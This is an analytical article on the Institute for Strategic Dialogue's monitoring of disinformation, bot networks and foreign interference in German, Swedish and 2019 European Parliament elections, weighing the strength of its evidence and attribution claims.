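# Election monitoring by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in Europe and the United States

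## The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the 2017 German election

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is a London research organisation and charity that studies extremism, hate speech and disinformation. The publisher George Weidenfeld and Sasha Havlicek founded it in 2006, and its stated purpose is to combat terrorism, extremism and authoritarianism. Its legal name is the Trialogue Educational Trust. Governments, foundations and technology companies fund it, often one project at a time. For example, the Open Society Foundations helped fund its study of the 2017 German election, and Reset Tech funded its study of the next one.

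ISD turned to elections after 2016, when hackers leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee during the American presidential campaign. Many in Germany feared a repeat. Days before the German vote of 24 September 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia pulling strings on both sides of the Atlantic* reported that Russian hackers had taken documents from the German parliament in 2015 and that nobody had yet published them.

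Disinformation here means false or misleading content spread to deceive people. Foreign interference is an attempt by a state or group abroad to influence another country's election by covert or deceptive means. Domestic disinformation comes mainly from people, parties or media inside the country holding the election. A bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, and a sock puppet is an account whose human owner pretends to be someone else. Both can be used for amplification, which means making content look more popular than it is, for instance by mass reposting. Facebook uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Much of the doubt about ISD's first German study concerns attribution, which means establishing who is behind an account or campaign.

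### How the 2017 study worked

ISD's partner was Arena, a programme on disinformation and propaganda that the historian Anne Applebaum ran at the London School of Economics. Applebaum and Pomerantsev worked with Melanie Smith and Chloe Colliver of ISD to look for Russian and other foreign attempts to influence the campaign. They published the results in December 2017 as *Make Germany Great Again*. The Open Society Foundations covered part of the cost with a grant, and Arena paid its own share from LSE programme funds.

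The team assumed from the start that Russian state-sponsored disinformation might target three audiences: the far right, the far left and Russian speakers in Germany. It drew a network map for each audience, grouping accounts by whom they follow. The team started with "seed" accounts, most of them known from earlier projects by ISD and the network-analysis company Graphika, then mapped the surrounding Twitter accounts and identified the influential ones. It refreshed the maps every four hours to see which links, videos and articles were spreading in each community and which crossed from one to another.

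To look beyond Twitter, the team used social listening tools, commercial software that collects public posts by keyword, hashtag, account or link. One of these, Crimson Hexagon, covered Facebook pages and groups, the Russian network VKontakte, blogs, forums and YouTube. Journalists and academics, several of them bilingual in Russian and German, supplied reporting and suggested what to search for. MEMO 98, a Slovak media-monitoring organisation, worked with Internews Ukraine to monitor eight Russian-linked or Russian-language outlets. MEMO 98's staff measured how much coverage each party and politician received and whether the tone was positive, neutral or negative. Its *Media Monitoring Findings* (2017) cover seven weeks between 8 July and 22 September.

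ISD built the Russian-German cluster partly from Russian accounts that had trolled German journalists and from prominent pro-Kremlin figures. The resulting group of about 1,500 accounts relied heavily on outlets such as RIA Novosti, RT and Sputnik, and mainstream news was absent. A cluster grown from these seeds would probably look like that whatever other Russian speakers in Germany were reading, which limits what the map can prove about them. Applebaum and Pomerantsev put the number of Russian speakers in Germany at two and a half to three million. Very little of what the cluster shared concerned the German election. Applebaum and Pomerantsev suggest that the political discussion may have taken place on forums and Russian-language platforms instead.

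### Russian state media and the AfD

The study centres on the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a nationalist and anti-immigration party that won more than 12.5 per cent of the vote in 2017. Applebaum and Pomerantsev found that the German-language services of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik were consistently negative about German officials and institutions in July and August, with the AfD as the only exception. Sputnik presented the AfD as a mainstream party that the establishment had treated badly, and left out the party's poll ratings.

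MEMO 98's own account supports this for Sputnik but much less for RT. On Radio Sputnik, the AfD was the only German subject with rather positive coverage. On RT Deutsch's website, MEMO 98 found that the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats, the Free Democrats and the AfD received comparable coverage "both in terms of time and tone", and RT's YouTube channel was generally balanced between the parties it covered most. Both RT and Sputnik were hostile to Angela Merkel and her government. The big Russian domestic channels gave the election little coverage, and it was not among the ten most covered topics on the three main ones.

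One chart in the ISD report obscures these differences by pooling the tone of coverage on Radio Sputnik, RT's YouTube channel and RTVD. It shows the AfD with the highest share of positive coverage. RTVD is a private Berlin broadcaster that the report elsewhere praises for its balance, so the pooled figure does not represent "Kremlin-affiliated media".

The report's glossary defines disinformation as any message that gives "a partial, distorted or false view or interpretation", regardless of intent, so the term covers slanted but accurate broadcasting. Sputnik was openly biased towards the AfD, but partisan broadcasting under a state outlet's own name is not by itself foreign interference in the sense used here.

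A story about Sweden is the clearest case in the study of a claim changing as it travelled:

1. In late June 2017 the Swedish chief of police called for greater cooperation to stem violence and crime in vulnerable areas.
2. On 25 June RT Deutsch reported this as a story about "no-go zones", which it described as immigrant hotbeds of crime, in language stronger than the police chief's own.
3. Russlanddeutsche für AfD, the party's website for Russian-Germans, then claimed that Muslim immigrants were attacking police in Germany too, and that the police needed greater powers. It quoted the Swedish chief as asking for international help because Muslim immigrants were tearing his country to pieces. He had said no such thing.
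4. On Twitter, pro-Kremlin bots that engaged with the story also pushed other damaging reports about Sweden, among them one about a music festival cancelled after alleged sexual assaults by migrants.

The original statement survives, so the distortion is easy to verify, but responsibility for it is harder to establish. RT exaggerated the statement, but the worst falsehood in the chain, an invented quotation, was domestic and appeared on the site of a German party, the AfD. Applebaum and Pomerantsev establish the order of events but do not show that the AfD site took its version from RT, and they give no figures for how many people read either page.

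### Bots and the story of a stolen election

The other narrative the team followed closely, electoral fraud, also began in Germany. After the regional election in North Rhine-Westphalia in May 2017, the AfD claimed that fraud had cost it votes. RT and Sputnik took up the claim, and semi-automated accounts amplified their coverage. In the month before the federal election, use of the hashtag #wahlbetrug ("election fraud") rose by 4,400 per cent in the far-right networks that ISD was watching. Applebaum and Pomerantsev give no base figure, so this 45-fold increase could be from 10 uses to 450 or from 10,000 to 450,000, which would lead to very different conclusions.

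The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined the same hashtag on the eve of the vote. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2017) describes how a tweet from @RenateBiller, a two-week-old account with 16 followers, collected more than 500 retweets between noon and evening. Many came from faceless accounts with Cyrillic names that also posted advertisements and pornography in Russian and English. This was good evidence of a botnet, a group of bots under common control, but much weaker evidence of a Russian state operation, which DFRLab did not claim. The researchers thought that either the botnet's manager supported the AfD or AfD supporters had paid for its services.

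ISD's numbers also point to something modest. The team classed 2,480 accounts as pro-Kremlin, and just over 60 of these, about 2.5 per cent, showed some form of automated behaviour. The label came from a machine-learning algorithm that sorted accounts by their profiles and follower relationships. It therefore describes the company an account keeps, and cannot show that anyone in Moscow controls it. The test for automation was a formula that the report does not print. (ISD's Swedish study a year later used a simple threshold of tweets per day, and did not assume that every account above it was a bot.)

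BuzzFeed's reporters, working with the project, found a man on VKontakte who said that he and thirty others in Russia were using bots to promote the AfD. His price was 2,000 euros for 15,000 posts and retweets, or about 13 cents each. He estimated that 80 tweets a minute would make a hashtag trend. At that rate, the package would last a little over three hours. The offer shows that amplification was cheap and openly sold. It is weaker evidence of what happened in the campaign, because a seller has reason to exaggerate his past work, and because anyone could buy the service, the offer does little to identify the buyers.

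Several researchers who watched the campaign saw little Russian activity on Twitter. Simon Hegelich, a political scientist at the Technical University of Munich, analysed 300 million tweets over six months with his colleagues. According to Korosec (2017), in *German researchers accuse Americans not Russians of meddling in its elections*, he told USA Today that they had not been able to track specific Russian activity. They found messages that came from, or were at least inspired by, the American alt-right, a loose white-nationalist movement. DFRLab, which ISD quotes, called the network of automated accounts in Germany "small in scale" compared with other countries. DFRLab had already concluded in *The Kremlin’s Amplifiers in Germany* (2017), published that June, that bots contributed less to the reach of Russian outlets than pro-Kremlin activists and far-right and anti-migrant users did.

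The Alliance for Securing Democracy, by contrast, called Russia "remarkably active" behind the scenes. Hegelich's failure to find Russian accounts among tweets does not quite refute that, because Russia could have been active on other platforms or through broadcasters. The Twitter counts are evidence of little more than a small botnet of unknown ownership.

### The far right abroad, and what "coordinated" means

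The best evidence of people in several countries working together concerns the far right. Applebaum and Pomerantsev report that accounts apparently based in the United States used the message board 4chan and the chat service Discord to advise German activists on making memes, creating fake accounts and hiding their tracks. One Discord server, set up to disrupt the election, had over 5,000 members from across the world. A German activist, Nikolai Alexander, founded it, and its declared aim was the strongest possible result for the AfD. It was therefore a domestic campaign with foreign helpers, though Applebaum and Pomerantsev do not say what proportion of those involved were foreign.

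The slogan in the report's title had less impact. ISD counted 2,961 posts with #MGGA ("Make Germany Great Again") across Twitter, Facebook, YouTube, blogs and forums between 1 July and 6 September, or about 44 a day.

The report's introduction refers to "clear and coordinated efforts" to influence all three audiences. That description is fair for the Discord server, whose members shared a goal and a place to plan, but not, or at least not yet, for the Russian-language accounts. The report itself states that it "remains unclear who was managing and/or directing" them. A botnet's accounts act together because someone controls them, but this alone does not connect that person with RT, Sputnik or the Russian government. The list of key findings places one botnet in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod, but the findings chapter gives no evidence for the location.

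The evidence is even weaker for the left. Some politicians of Die Linke, the left-wing party, appeared regularly on RT and Sputnik, but left-wing users mostly shared mainstream newspapers and were more likely than others to share articles debunking false stories. The separate executive summary of ISD's *Make Germany Great Again* nevertheless uses stronger language than the full text, and stronger than the evidence supports, describing "highly coordinated campaigns" by the American and European alt-right in support of the AfD.

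### Did Russian media win votes among Russian-Germans?

Most Russian speakers in Germany are descendants of Germans who had settled in Russia and who later returned as citizens. They were an obvious audience for Russian media, and before the election Constanze Stelzenmüller, who had testified on Russian interference to the US Senate, told KPBS (2017) of an apparent spike in social media traffic aimed at them. On VKontakte, 90 per cent of the most popular posts about the election supported the AfD, according to the closing instalment of DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*. Applebaum and Pomerantsev compared the AfD's results in four towns with those in neighbourhoods where many Russian-Germans live:

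| Town | AfD vote overall | Russian-German area | AfD vote there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pforzheim | 19.3% | Buckenberg | 37% |
| Detmold | 9.9% | Herberhausen | 32% |
| Waldbröl | 14.7% | Eichen | 50.4% |
| Osnabrück | 6.2% | Südkreis | 17% |

The gaps are large, but they do not offer the insights into "the impact of pro-Kremlin content" that the authors claim. The figures cover whole areas, so they do not show how the Russian-Germans in Buckenberg voted or what they had watched. Turnout in such areas was only around 50 per cent, against a national average that the authors give as 78. The authors concede that these neighbourhoods also suffer from poverty and unemployment, that the AfD does well in deprived areas generally, and that its best results came in eastern districts with few or no Russian-Germans.

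They also supply a rival explanation, which is that the AfD may have won over neglected voters by courting them in their own language, without help from Moscow. It was the first and only party with a Russian-language campaign strategy, and it put up Russian-German candidates, two of whom won seats. Separating the two influences would have required a survey asking individual voters about their choice and their media habits, which the project did not run. The researchers acknowledge in general terms that they cannot establish a causal link between interference and voting, a problem that returned in ISD's work on the 2019 European elections.

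### The German elections of 2021 and 2025

Four years later, ISD's German branch gave priority to domestic disinformation and defined disinformation more narrowly, as the deliberate spread of false information. For *Bundestagswahl 2021*, Smirnova, Ahonen and colleagues (2022) combined daily observation of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Telegram and VKontakte with keyword searches. They found at least 68,215 tweets and 3,819 public Facebook posts in German about alleged election fraud between March and October 2021. Keyword searches can also catch posts that mock or rebut the fraud claims, so these totals are a better measure of how much the claims were discussed than of how much disinformation was spread.

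The people spreading the claims were mainly AfD supporters, Covid sceptics, conspiracy influencers and far-right groups, and several of them borrowed from Donald Trump's false account of the 2020 American election. They also drew on real mistakes. Two days before the vote, the broadcaster ARD accidentally published made-up projections during a technical test. On the eve of the election, German-language Twitter users posted #Wahlbetrug 9,652 times. In Berlin the irregularities were serious enough for the federal returning officer to contest the results in six constituencies. Smirnova and colleagues note that much of the criticism there was justified, but that some groups treated the errors as deliberate fraud.

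They concluded that disinformation about the integrity of the vote had mostly stayed within these circles. ISD's *Transatlantic Lies*, published before the election, had reported the same about false claims on postal voting. Attacks on candidates spread further. Between February and July 2021, 18 of the 100 most-shared public Facebook posts about Annalena Baerbock, the Green candidate for chancellor, contained false information or conspiracy stories. One claim was that she wanted to ban pets to protect the climate.

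By 2025 covert Russian operations had become a central concern. ISD's *Country Report* (2025), written with other organisations, describes three operations as aligned with Russia. Doppelgänger imitates the websites of trusted news media. Operation Overload tries to overwhelm researchers and newsrooms with invented reports. In the German campaign it used more than 50 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and about 6,000 inauthentic accounts boosted their posts. Storm-1516 stages videos and plants them on sites that pose as news outlets. The newsroom Correctiv and the company NewsGuard found more than 100 such sites. *Country Report* also criticises the AfD for using AI-generated content and impersonation in ways that resembled the foreign operations.

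The evidence for attribution was stronger than in 2017, because several organisations had tracked these operations across countries and knew their habits. Scale remained hard to judge, because thousands of fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that might otherwise show how many people saw a post. Overload's material was also mostly in English, which suggests that it was aimed more at the international press than at German voters. ISD and its partners named Russia as the leading foreign threat in the elections of 2017, 2021 and 2025, on the basis of 100 public reports. Eighty of these were media reports and the other twenty were incident reports from the 2025 campaign, so the comparison partly reflects what journalists chose to cover and how closely the partners were watching in 2025.

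Claims of fraud were still circulating days before the 2025 vote, when videos appeared to show ballots in Leipzig without the AfD on them and AfD votes being shredded in Hamburg. The authorities declared the ballots fake, and Correctiv and another research group, the Gnida Project, traced the videos to Storm-1516. Russian outlets had repeated a German party's complaint in 2017, but this time a Russia-aligned operation was fabricating the evidence. Maristany de las Casas (2026) found in *An old dog with no new tricks* that Operation Overload was active again in 2026, targeting German regional elections with fabricated and manipulated content.

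## The 2018 Swedish election

Sweden voted on 9 September 2018, a year after Germany. Immigration dominated much of the campaign. The nationalist Sweden Democrats had reached 28.5 per cent in a June poll but finished on 17.5. Alternative for Sweden, a party to their right that modelled itself on the German AfD, had launched in March. Mindful of foreign attempts to influence votes in the United States, France and Germany, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency paid ISD and the London School of Economics to monitor the election. The Local's *Sweden told to step up its game to fight international smear campaign* (2018) quotes the agency as saying it wanted "an external analysis".

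In *Smearing Sweden* (October 2018), Colliver, Pomerantsev and colleagues asked whether anyone abroad had tried to influence how Swedes voted and, separately, whether anyone was attacking Sweden's reputation in other countries. Their answer was largely no to the first question and clearly yes to the second. Only the first concerns foreign interference in an election. A British vlogger who tells Americans that Sweden is collapsing may be spreading falsehoods, but he is not trying to influence how Swedes vote.

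### Few attempts to reach Swedish voters

The team used much the same methods and partners as in Germany, and looked for Russian state media and automated accounts supporting the two nationalist parties. It detected no bots or amplification that it could link to the Kremlin. Russia also had few channels for reaching Swedes. Sputnik had closed its Nordic-language services in 2016 for lack of an audience, and NewsVoice, a Swedish blog that carried pro-Kremlin material, had 453 followers on Twitter.

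The message board 4chan had been a base for American activists in 2016, so the researchers archived every thread on its "Politically Incorrect" board between 6 August and 10 September whose first post contained "Swede", "Sweden" or "Swedish". Of these 713 threads, 319 mentioned the election, and 56 of those called for action, sometimes only by asking people to share a post. The number of posts about Sweden stayed level until election day. Users argued over which of the two parties to help, and the researchers found no coordinated activity on the big platforms that they could trace to the board. Of the threads that formed an organised "Swedish Election General" campaign, 44 per cent appeared to come from Denmark, although users can easily disguise the country flag that 4chan displays.

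The same campaign had a Discord channel where members discussed setting up spam accounts and flooding a live television debate with messages. One member complained that only about seven people seemed to be writing there and that the rest might as well be journalists from the newspaper *Expressen*. The previous year's German server had been far larger. openDemocracy's *Meme warfare in the Swedish context* asked whether such tactics had stopped working, but this evidence suggests that hardly anyone tried them.

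Amplification was easier to find. At least 55 anonymous, single-issue and very busy Twitter accounts promoted Alternative for Sweden, which won 0.31 per cent of the vote. Colliver and colleagues thought many of them were probably automated, but could not establish whether they were coordinated or who had set them up. Many had been created years earlier and first became active in the spring of 2018 or in August. The timing looks suspicious, though the party's launch in March would also have prompted some real supporters to start tweeting that spring. Only one account had previously been active in foreign elections. It had backed Donald Trump in 2016 and Marine Le Pen in 2017, changing its display name each time but keeping its handle. Colliver and colleagues treat it as probably international, which is plausible, though a Swede could have supported all three.

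The researchers looked for activity that helped the far right in public posts, and could not get into closed Facebook groups. Kragh, a Swedish specialist on Russian influence, instead found two forged documents that implicated the Sweden Democrats in a Russian intelligence operation. They appeared on the website Pressbladet on 20 August 2018, and a secondary aim seems to have been to discredit Ukraine and NATO. Kragh calls the forgeries a "perhaps botched campaign" to smear the election process. He does not know who was behind them, but a few markers point to a Russian-sponsored actor.

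If Kragh is right, there was at least one covert foreign attempt, and it portrayed the Sweden Democrats as villains. A search for bots and broadcasters that favoured the party would probably miss it. But the forgeries do little to weaken ISD's conclusion about scale, and Kragh saw no major disturbances.

### The test of 50 tweets a day

To see what busy accounts were promoting, ISD collected tweets carrying the election tags #svpol and #val2018 from 9 July to 23 September and classified the articles they linked to. It called an account highly active if

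total posts, including retweets ÷ days since the account was created ≥ 50.

Anyone with the data can repeat this test, unlike the 2017 formula, which was not published. However, it measures how much an account posts, which only suggests automation. Fifty posts a day is about three an hour over sixteen waking hours, and a retweet takes one click, so an enthusiast or a journalist can exceed that without automation. A careful bot operator can stay below the threshold by spreading posts over more accounts.

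Averaging over an account's whole life further weakens the test. A four-year-old account that was silent until August and then posted 200 times a day for a month would average about four posts a day. Many of the accounts promoting Alternative for Sweden had this kind of history, so the test could have missed the pattern that made them suspicious. Colliver and colleagues wrote only that the highly active group "likely include some cyborgs and bots", a cyborg being an account that a person runs with some help from software.

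The paper was less cautious with its results, describing highly active accounts as "particularly prevalent" in promoting articles hostile to the governing Social Democrats or favourable to the Sweden Democrats. These accounts supplied about 15 per cent of retweets of the first group of articles and 14 per cent of the second. Yet across the 20 sites that Twitter users shared most in the election debate, the share from highly active accounts ranged from 0.5 to 20.1 per cent. It was 14 per cent or more at 14 of the sites and above 15 per cent at ten. The list includes the public broadcasters and the big daily papers, so 14 or 15 per cent looks ordinary for Swedish political Twitter that summer.

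The comparison is rough because the percentages are shares of different things. The 15 per cent is a share of retweets of articles that took a stance against one party, whichever site published them. The site figures are shares of everything users shared from a given site, partisan or not. A fair test would compare the 15 per cent with the figure for articles that favoured the Social Democrats or opposed the Sweden Democrats, which the paper does not include.

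The sample is also limited because ISD classified only the 658 of its 1,909 collected articles that had at least 30 shares, a cut-off that favours articles promoted by active accounts. ISD also lost coverage from two days before the vote because of a server failure.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency, a government body that ran its own bot study during the campaign, found a stronger slant than ISD did. Its researcher Johan Fernquist said that the number of bots discussing politics on Twitter had nearly doubled from July to August, according to SBS's *Sweden fears online election interference*. *The Kremlin's Trojan Horses 3* reports that 47 per cent of the bots the agency analysed supported the Sweden Democrats and 29 per cent supported Alternative for Sweden. Hedman (2018), a study of Swedish election news on Twitter, cites the agency's finding that bots linked to the far-right sites Samhällsnytt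 and Fria Tider more often than regular accounts did. ISD found some highly active accounts behind every commonly used outlet, and only slightly higher proportions behind those two sites.

The two results need not conflict, because bots and highly active accounts are different things. A slant among bots is also weak evidence of who runs them. ISD saw no obvious foreign links among the highly active accounts it examined and concluded that they were "most likely directed from within Sweden". That is a reasonable guess, but foreign operators may have hidden their origin, and many of the accounts may not have been directed by anyone.

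### The campaign against Sweden's image

MEMO 98 counted more than 520 stories on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik that focused on Sweden or mentioned it between 16 July and 8 September. Migration policy was a leading theme. RT's websites were mostly negative or neutral about Sweden, its government and its police, and positive or neutral about the Sweden Democrats, whom RT's German site openly supported.

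The total averages only between nine and ten stories a day across eleven websites and video channels, and it includes passing mentions. None of these outlets published in Swedish. Posts about an English-language RT documentary, *Testing Tolerance*, give some idea of the audience. ISD found 1,267 public posts about it, and of the 670 with a known location, 39 per cent came from the United States and 13 per cent from Sweden.

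Graphika mapped the Twitter network behind these stories, this time starting from 16 seed accounts, two hashtags and two keywords, including "Swedistan" and "Swexit". The map contained roughly 9,000 accounts. White-identity groups and the North American right together made up more than half of them, and the Swedish right made up about a tenth.

The choice of seeds shaped the map, as it did for the Russian-German cluster of 2017, and the map also includes people who merely follow the attackers. Colliver and colleagues describe "what appears to be a coordinated campaign", but people who share a grievance and follow one another would produce much the same map without any plan.

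The timing of the posts is better evidence of this network's aims, and most of the network seems to have used Sweden as an example in arguments about migration at home. On the evening of 13 August, fires destroyed or damaged 89 cars in and around Gothenburg. The British commentator Katie Hopkins blamed "migrants" before the police had released any evidence about suspects, and Breitbart placed the fires in "no-go zones", a term that the Swedish police reject. Use of "Sweden" as a hashtag in English, German, Dutch and French peaked around 14 August and was much lower around election day, although anyone trying to sway the vote would have had reason to post more in September.

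Two smaller cases addressed different audiences. Poland Daily, an English-language channel whose parent company receives sponsorship from Polish state firms and ministries, regularly ran hostile stories about Sweden for readers abroad. The Swedish branch of the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir addressed voters with a Facebook video urging Muslims not to vote. The video had over 10,000 views, but only 73 users shared it.

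### "Valfusk"

Election fraud, *valfusk* in Swedish, was the story that came closest to linking the two campaigns. ISD counted just over 42,000 tweets using variations of the word between 2 and 28 September. More than 2,000 were posted before the result, and 13,558 on 10 September, the day after the vote.

Most of the claims began with real problems, such as missing ballot papers, late postal votes or the election authority's website failing during the count. Far-right users then presented these as a plot against the Sweden Democrats. The public broadcaster SVT was among the sites they linked to most, with 1,306 links. They also used a report by Democracy Volunteers, a British group of election observers. The group called the election "generally well run" but said its observers had seen or heard of family voting, where relatives go into the booth together, at 46 per cent of polling stations.

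Colliver and colleagues argue that the 2,000 early tweets suggest "a coordinated attempt to seed the terminology of election fraud". Their own report contains a simpler explanation. By 24 August the Sweden Democrats had set up a Facebook group for reports of fraud, and they also collected reports through a website. That day a popular YouTuber known as the Angry Foreigner released a video telling viewers what kinds of cheating to watch for. Once a large party has publicly asked its supporters to look for fraud, many of them will use the word without anyone coordinating their tweets. The count, like the German one of 2021, includes posts that mocked or reported the claims. The 2,000 tweets amount to about 250 a day over eight days, and make up less than 5 per cent of the eventual total.

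Identical posts appearing within minutes of each other, or instructions that the accounts then followed, would be stronger signs of coordination. One ISD finding points to possible coordination. Some of the suspicious accounts that had promoted Alternative for Sweden were among the ten that used the fraud terms most, which suggests that somebody had repurposed them or that their owners had taken up a new cause. The account with the American and French past used the terms 185 times, or about once in every 230 tweets counted.

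The evidence that Swedes led the spread of the fraud story is much stronger. The party's appeal came first, the leading domains were mainly Swedish, and foreign outlets such as Breitbart, Voice of Europe and the German blog Journalistenwatch followed in English and German after the vote. Members of the Discord channel had talked about promoting the story, but ISD found little sign that the channel reached anyone. The story was domestic disinformation where it presented known mistakes as deliberate fraud, and foreign far-right media then used it as another example of Sweden failing.

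### The elections of 2022 and 2026

The use of bots was disputed again at the next election, in September 2022. On 31 August the journalist Mattias Beijmo used an analysis by Albert Escorcia, a journalist who specialises in disinformation, to argue in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that somebody had manipulated the campaign on Twitter. Logically Facts' *Double Check* objected that the data had not been fully published or verified, so other researchers could not tell whether the accounts were bots. Days before the vote Mikael Östlund, a spokesperson for the Swedish agency that monitors foreign influence, told Euronews (2022) that the agency had seen no coordinated information campaign against Sweden during the election.

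Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency counts two major influence campaigns against the country in 2022 and 2023. In *Russian Information Influence Operations Towards Sweden*, Kragh (2024) names Sweden's cooperation with NATO and military support for Ukraine as key Russian targets, and migration and crime as divisions for Russia to exploit. Ahead of the September 2026 election, the agency judged that Swedish elections were not a priority for Russian information influence.

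On 18 August 2026 the Russia-aligned Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, released at least six fake news videos aimed at the governing parties, Ukraine and Ukrainian refugees, among others. One carried the branding of the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. Nazari and Smirnova report in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that individual posts drew between 133,000 and 211,000 views, but that many of these views were probably artificial and few real users engaged with the posts. X took the videos down within six days.

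ISD was following the same operation in the German state elections that summer, and its methods had changed considerably since it counted tweets per day. Maristany de las Casas looked at when posts appeared and how the reaction to them grew. All 269 posts in his sample went out between Monday and Friday, and one that he tracked received all its likes in one burst within an hour. Another had 110,200 views and no comments, and came from an account with two followers that had never posted anything else. The 2018 test of tweets per day would miss such accounts, because many of them publish or repost one item and then stop posting.

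It would also miss accounts that never post. Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026) reports that before the 2026 vote, researchers identified more than 8,500 suspicious accounts on X, which drew attention because they followed Swedish political figures.

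## The 2019 European Parliament elections in six countries

Voters in 28 countries elected the European Parliament between 23 and 26 May 2019. ISD monitored six of those countries: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. It had published its main findings on earlier elections in Germany and Sweden after the results were known, but this time it tried to detect covert campaigns while they were running and disrupt them before people voted. ISD published an interim briefing, *2019 EU Elections Information Operations Analysis* (2019), on 24 May, while voting was under way. The full account, *Click Here For Outrage* by Colliver, Guhl and colleagues, followed in 2020 and reported that ISD and its partners had uncovered 18 cases.

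### From collecting posts to acting on them

The project had four stages:

1. **Collection.** ISD gathered public posts with Crimson Hexagon and used CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool, to follow public pages and groups. Researchers also saved material by hand from Discord, VKontakte and closed Facebook groups, which had been out of reach in Sweden. MEMO 98 monitored broadcasters, and other partners supplied polling.
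2. **Analysis.** For each country, at least one data analyst and one political analyst looked for suspicious patterns in accounts, links and hashtags. They compared what they found with national law and the platforms' own rules, and tried to establish who was responsible.
3. **Strategy.** Another team decided which leads mattered most to the election or to people's safety, and what to do about them.
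4. **Response.** ISD could report accounts to a platform, report suspected crimes to the police, brief policymakers or warn people who were about to become targets. It could also go to the press, either to alert the public or to put pressure on a company or government that had failed to act.

The strategy stage was needed because publicity can backfire. Although exposing a network of fake accounts may put readers on their guard, drawing attention to an obscure falsehood may give it a larger audience. Colliver and colleagues admit that they made these decisions knowing little about how much effect any campaign was having.

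### "Deceptive, distortive or illegal"

ISD looked for what it called "malign information activities", meaning those that deceived audiences, distorted the available flow of information or broke the law. Sock puppets are an example of deception, and bot networks are an example of distortion. Illegal activity could include hate speech, harassment, defamation or in-kind support from abroad for a political party.

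This test rightly covers much more than disinformation. A thousand fake accounts promoting an accurate newspaper article mislead people about how popular it is, and a search for false statements would miss them. But the test does not require intent, and an activity has to meet only one of the three conditions. "Distortive" is the hardest to apply, because nobody can say what an undistorted flow of political information would look like.

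Some of the published cases include harsh but apparently lawful politics. One concerns the AfD's Facebook posts on climate change, which ISD found by searching for words such as *Klimahysterie* ("climate hysteria") and *Klimareligion*. The party disputed well-established science and some of its politicians abused the activist Greta Thunberg, but it posted openly on its own page. Another concerns Sawsan Chebli, a Social Democrat whom far-right users attacked for wearing a Rolex. More than 26,000 tweets mentioned the affair in five days of October 2018. Some of the attacks were threats, and the abuse drove her off Facebook, but the count also includes ordinary criticism. An endnote mentions a YouTuber who made more than 30 videos about Chebli and was acquitted by a German court of insulting her.

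How broad the test is matters more when it may lead to a request to remove accounts. ISD itself reported in its interim briefing that far-right networks in Germany appeared to have exploited Twitter's system for reporting disinformation. Twitter had suspended anti-AfD activists and Jewish-interest newspapers, or removed their posts.

### The Spanish network

The largest network that ISD described in detail was in Spain, where 2,882 Twitter accounts promoted the nationalist party Vox and attacked Islam, immigration and the financier George Soros. In one case, a local Vox account shared a video of a riot in Algeria after somebody had changed the caption so that it seemed to show a Muslim neighbourhood in France.

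In 2019 the network posted an average of 152,907 tweets a day. That comes to

152,907 ÷ 2,882 ≈ 53 tweets per account per day,

which is only just above ISD's Swedish threshold of 50 and does not by itself show automation. The better evidence came from other signs. Over two years, a third of all the links that the network posted led to tuitutil.net, a service that partly automates tasks such as following other accounts. The ten busiest accounts were fairly new and had very similar names and identical Spanish and Venezuelan flag emojis, yet each had posted hundreds of thousands of tweets. Colliver and colleagues conclude that the activity was at least semi-automated. That is convincing for those ten, but it leaves open how many of the other 2,872 were bots, since a person can use a following tool and still write every tweet.

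Most of the network's tweets also appear not to have mentioned Vox. The network mentioned the party in 4.4 million tweets in the year to 23 April 2019. At its 2019 rate, it would have posted about 17.3 million tweets between 1 January and that date. Even if every mention of Vox fell within those months, they would make up only about a quarter of its output.

The interim briefing reported 7.4 billion "potential impressions" for the Vox tweets, meaning the number of times they could have appeared in somebody's timeline, and valued this exposure at over $500,000. At the briefing's stated price of $3.50 per thousand impressions, the exposure would be worth almost $26 million, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or incomplete. The full report includes neither the impressions total nor the valuation, and potential impressions are a poor measure of how many people read the tweets.

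ISD investigated the network with the newspaper *El País*, which published the story on 26 April, two days before Spain's general election and a month before the European one. They found that the accounts had opposed the Venezuelan government, gone quiet, and become active again in 2017. *Click Here For Outrage* says activists in Venezuela managed them. Colliver (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, is slightly more cautious, describing the network as "seemingly co-ordinated" from Venezuela. If the attribution is right, this was foreign interference by a private group, with Spanish party supporters and candidates helping to spread its messages. Vox denied any connection with the automated accounts that promoted it.

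The press exposure came in time, but reporting the accounts achieved little. Twitter removed 39 of the 2,882 accounts, about 1.4 per cent. Its staff explained to ISD how they had classified the accounts, so the low figure may mean that Twitter was too lenient or that most of the accounts had not broken its rules. Many of the accounts went quiet after the spring elections, which is consistent with a campaign that had achieved its purpose, though supporters also lose interest once a vote is over.

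### Poland and the Notre Dame fire

In Poland, ISD identified 803 Twitter accounts that spread antisemitic content. Their posts referred to Jews more than 92,900 times in a year, or about once every three days per account. One common subject was a 2018 American law that requires the State Department to report on how European countries compensate Holocaust survivors and their families for stolen property. The far-right party Konfederacja claimed the law could cost Poland up to $300 billion.

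The interim briefing described these accounts as sock puppets and suspected bots that spread "anti-semitic and pro-Russian messages". A year later, Colliver and colleagues called them a "seemingly co-ordinated network" and listed the people behind them as unknown. They also described the posts as referring to Jews 92,900 times, rather than as more than 92,000 antisemitic messages. The later wording is safer. The only sign of coordination given in the full report is that the accounts used the same hashtags. This is weak evidence of a common organiser, because many Poles were arguing about the American law, and a party and a nationalist association were both campaigning against it.

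Evidence of planning was stronger after the fire at Notre Dame in Paris on 15 April 2019. 4chan users urged one another to share photographs of smiling Muslims near the cathedral, and posted pictures taken in unrelated settings for others to use. The photographs were real, but new captions presented them as evidence that Muslims were celebrating the fire or had caused it. Correcting such a post is harder than exposing a fake photograph, because the fact-checker has to find out when and where the picture was taken.

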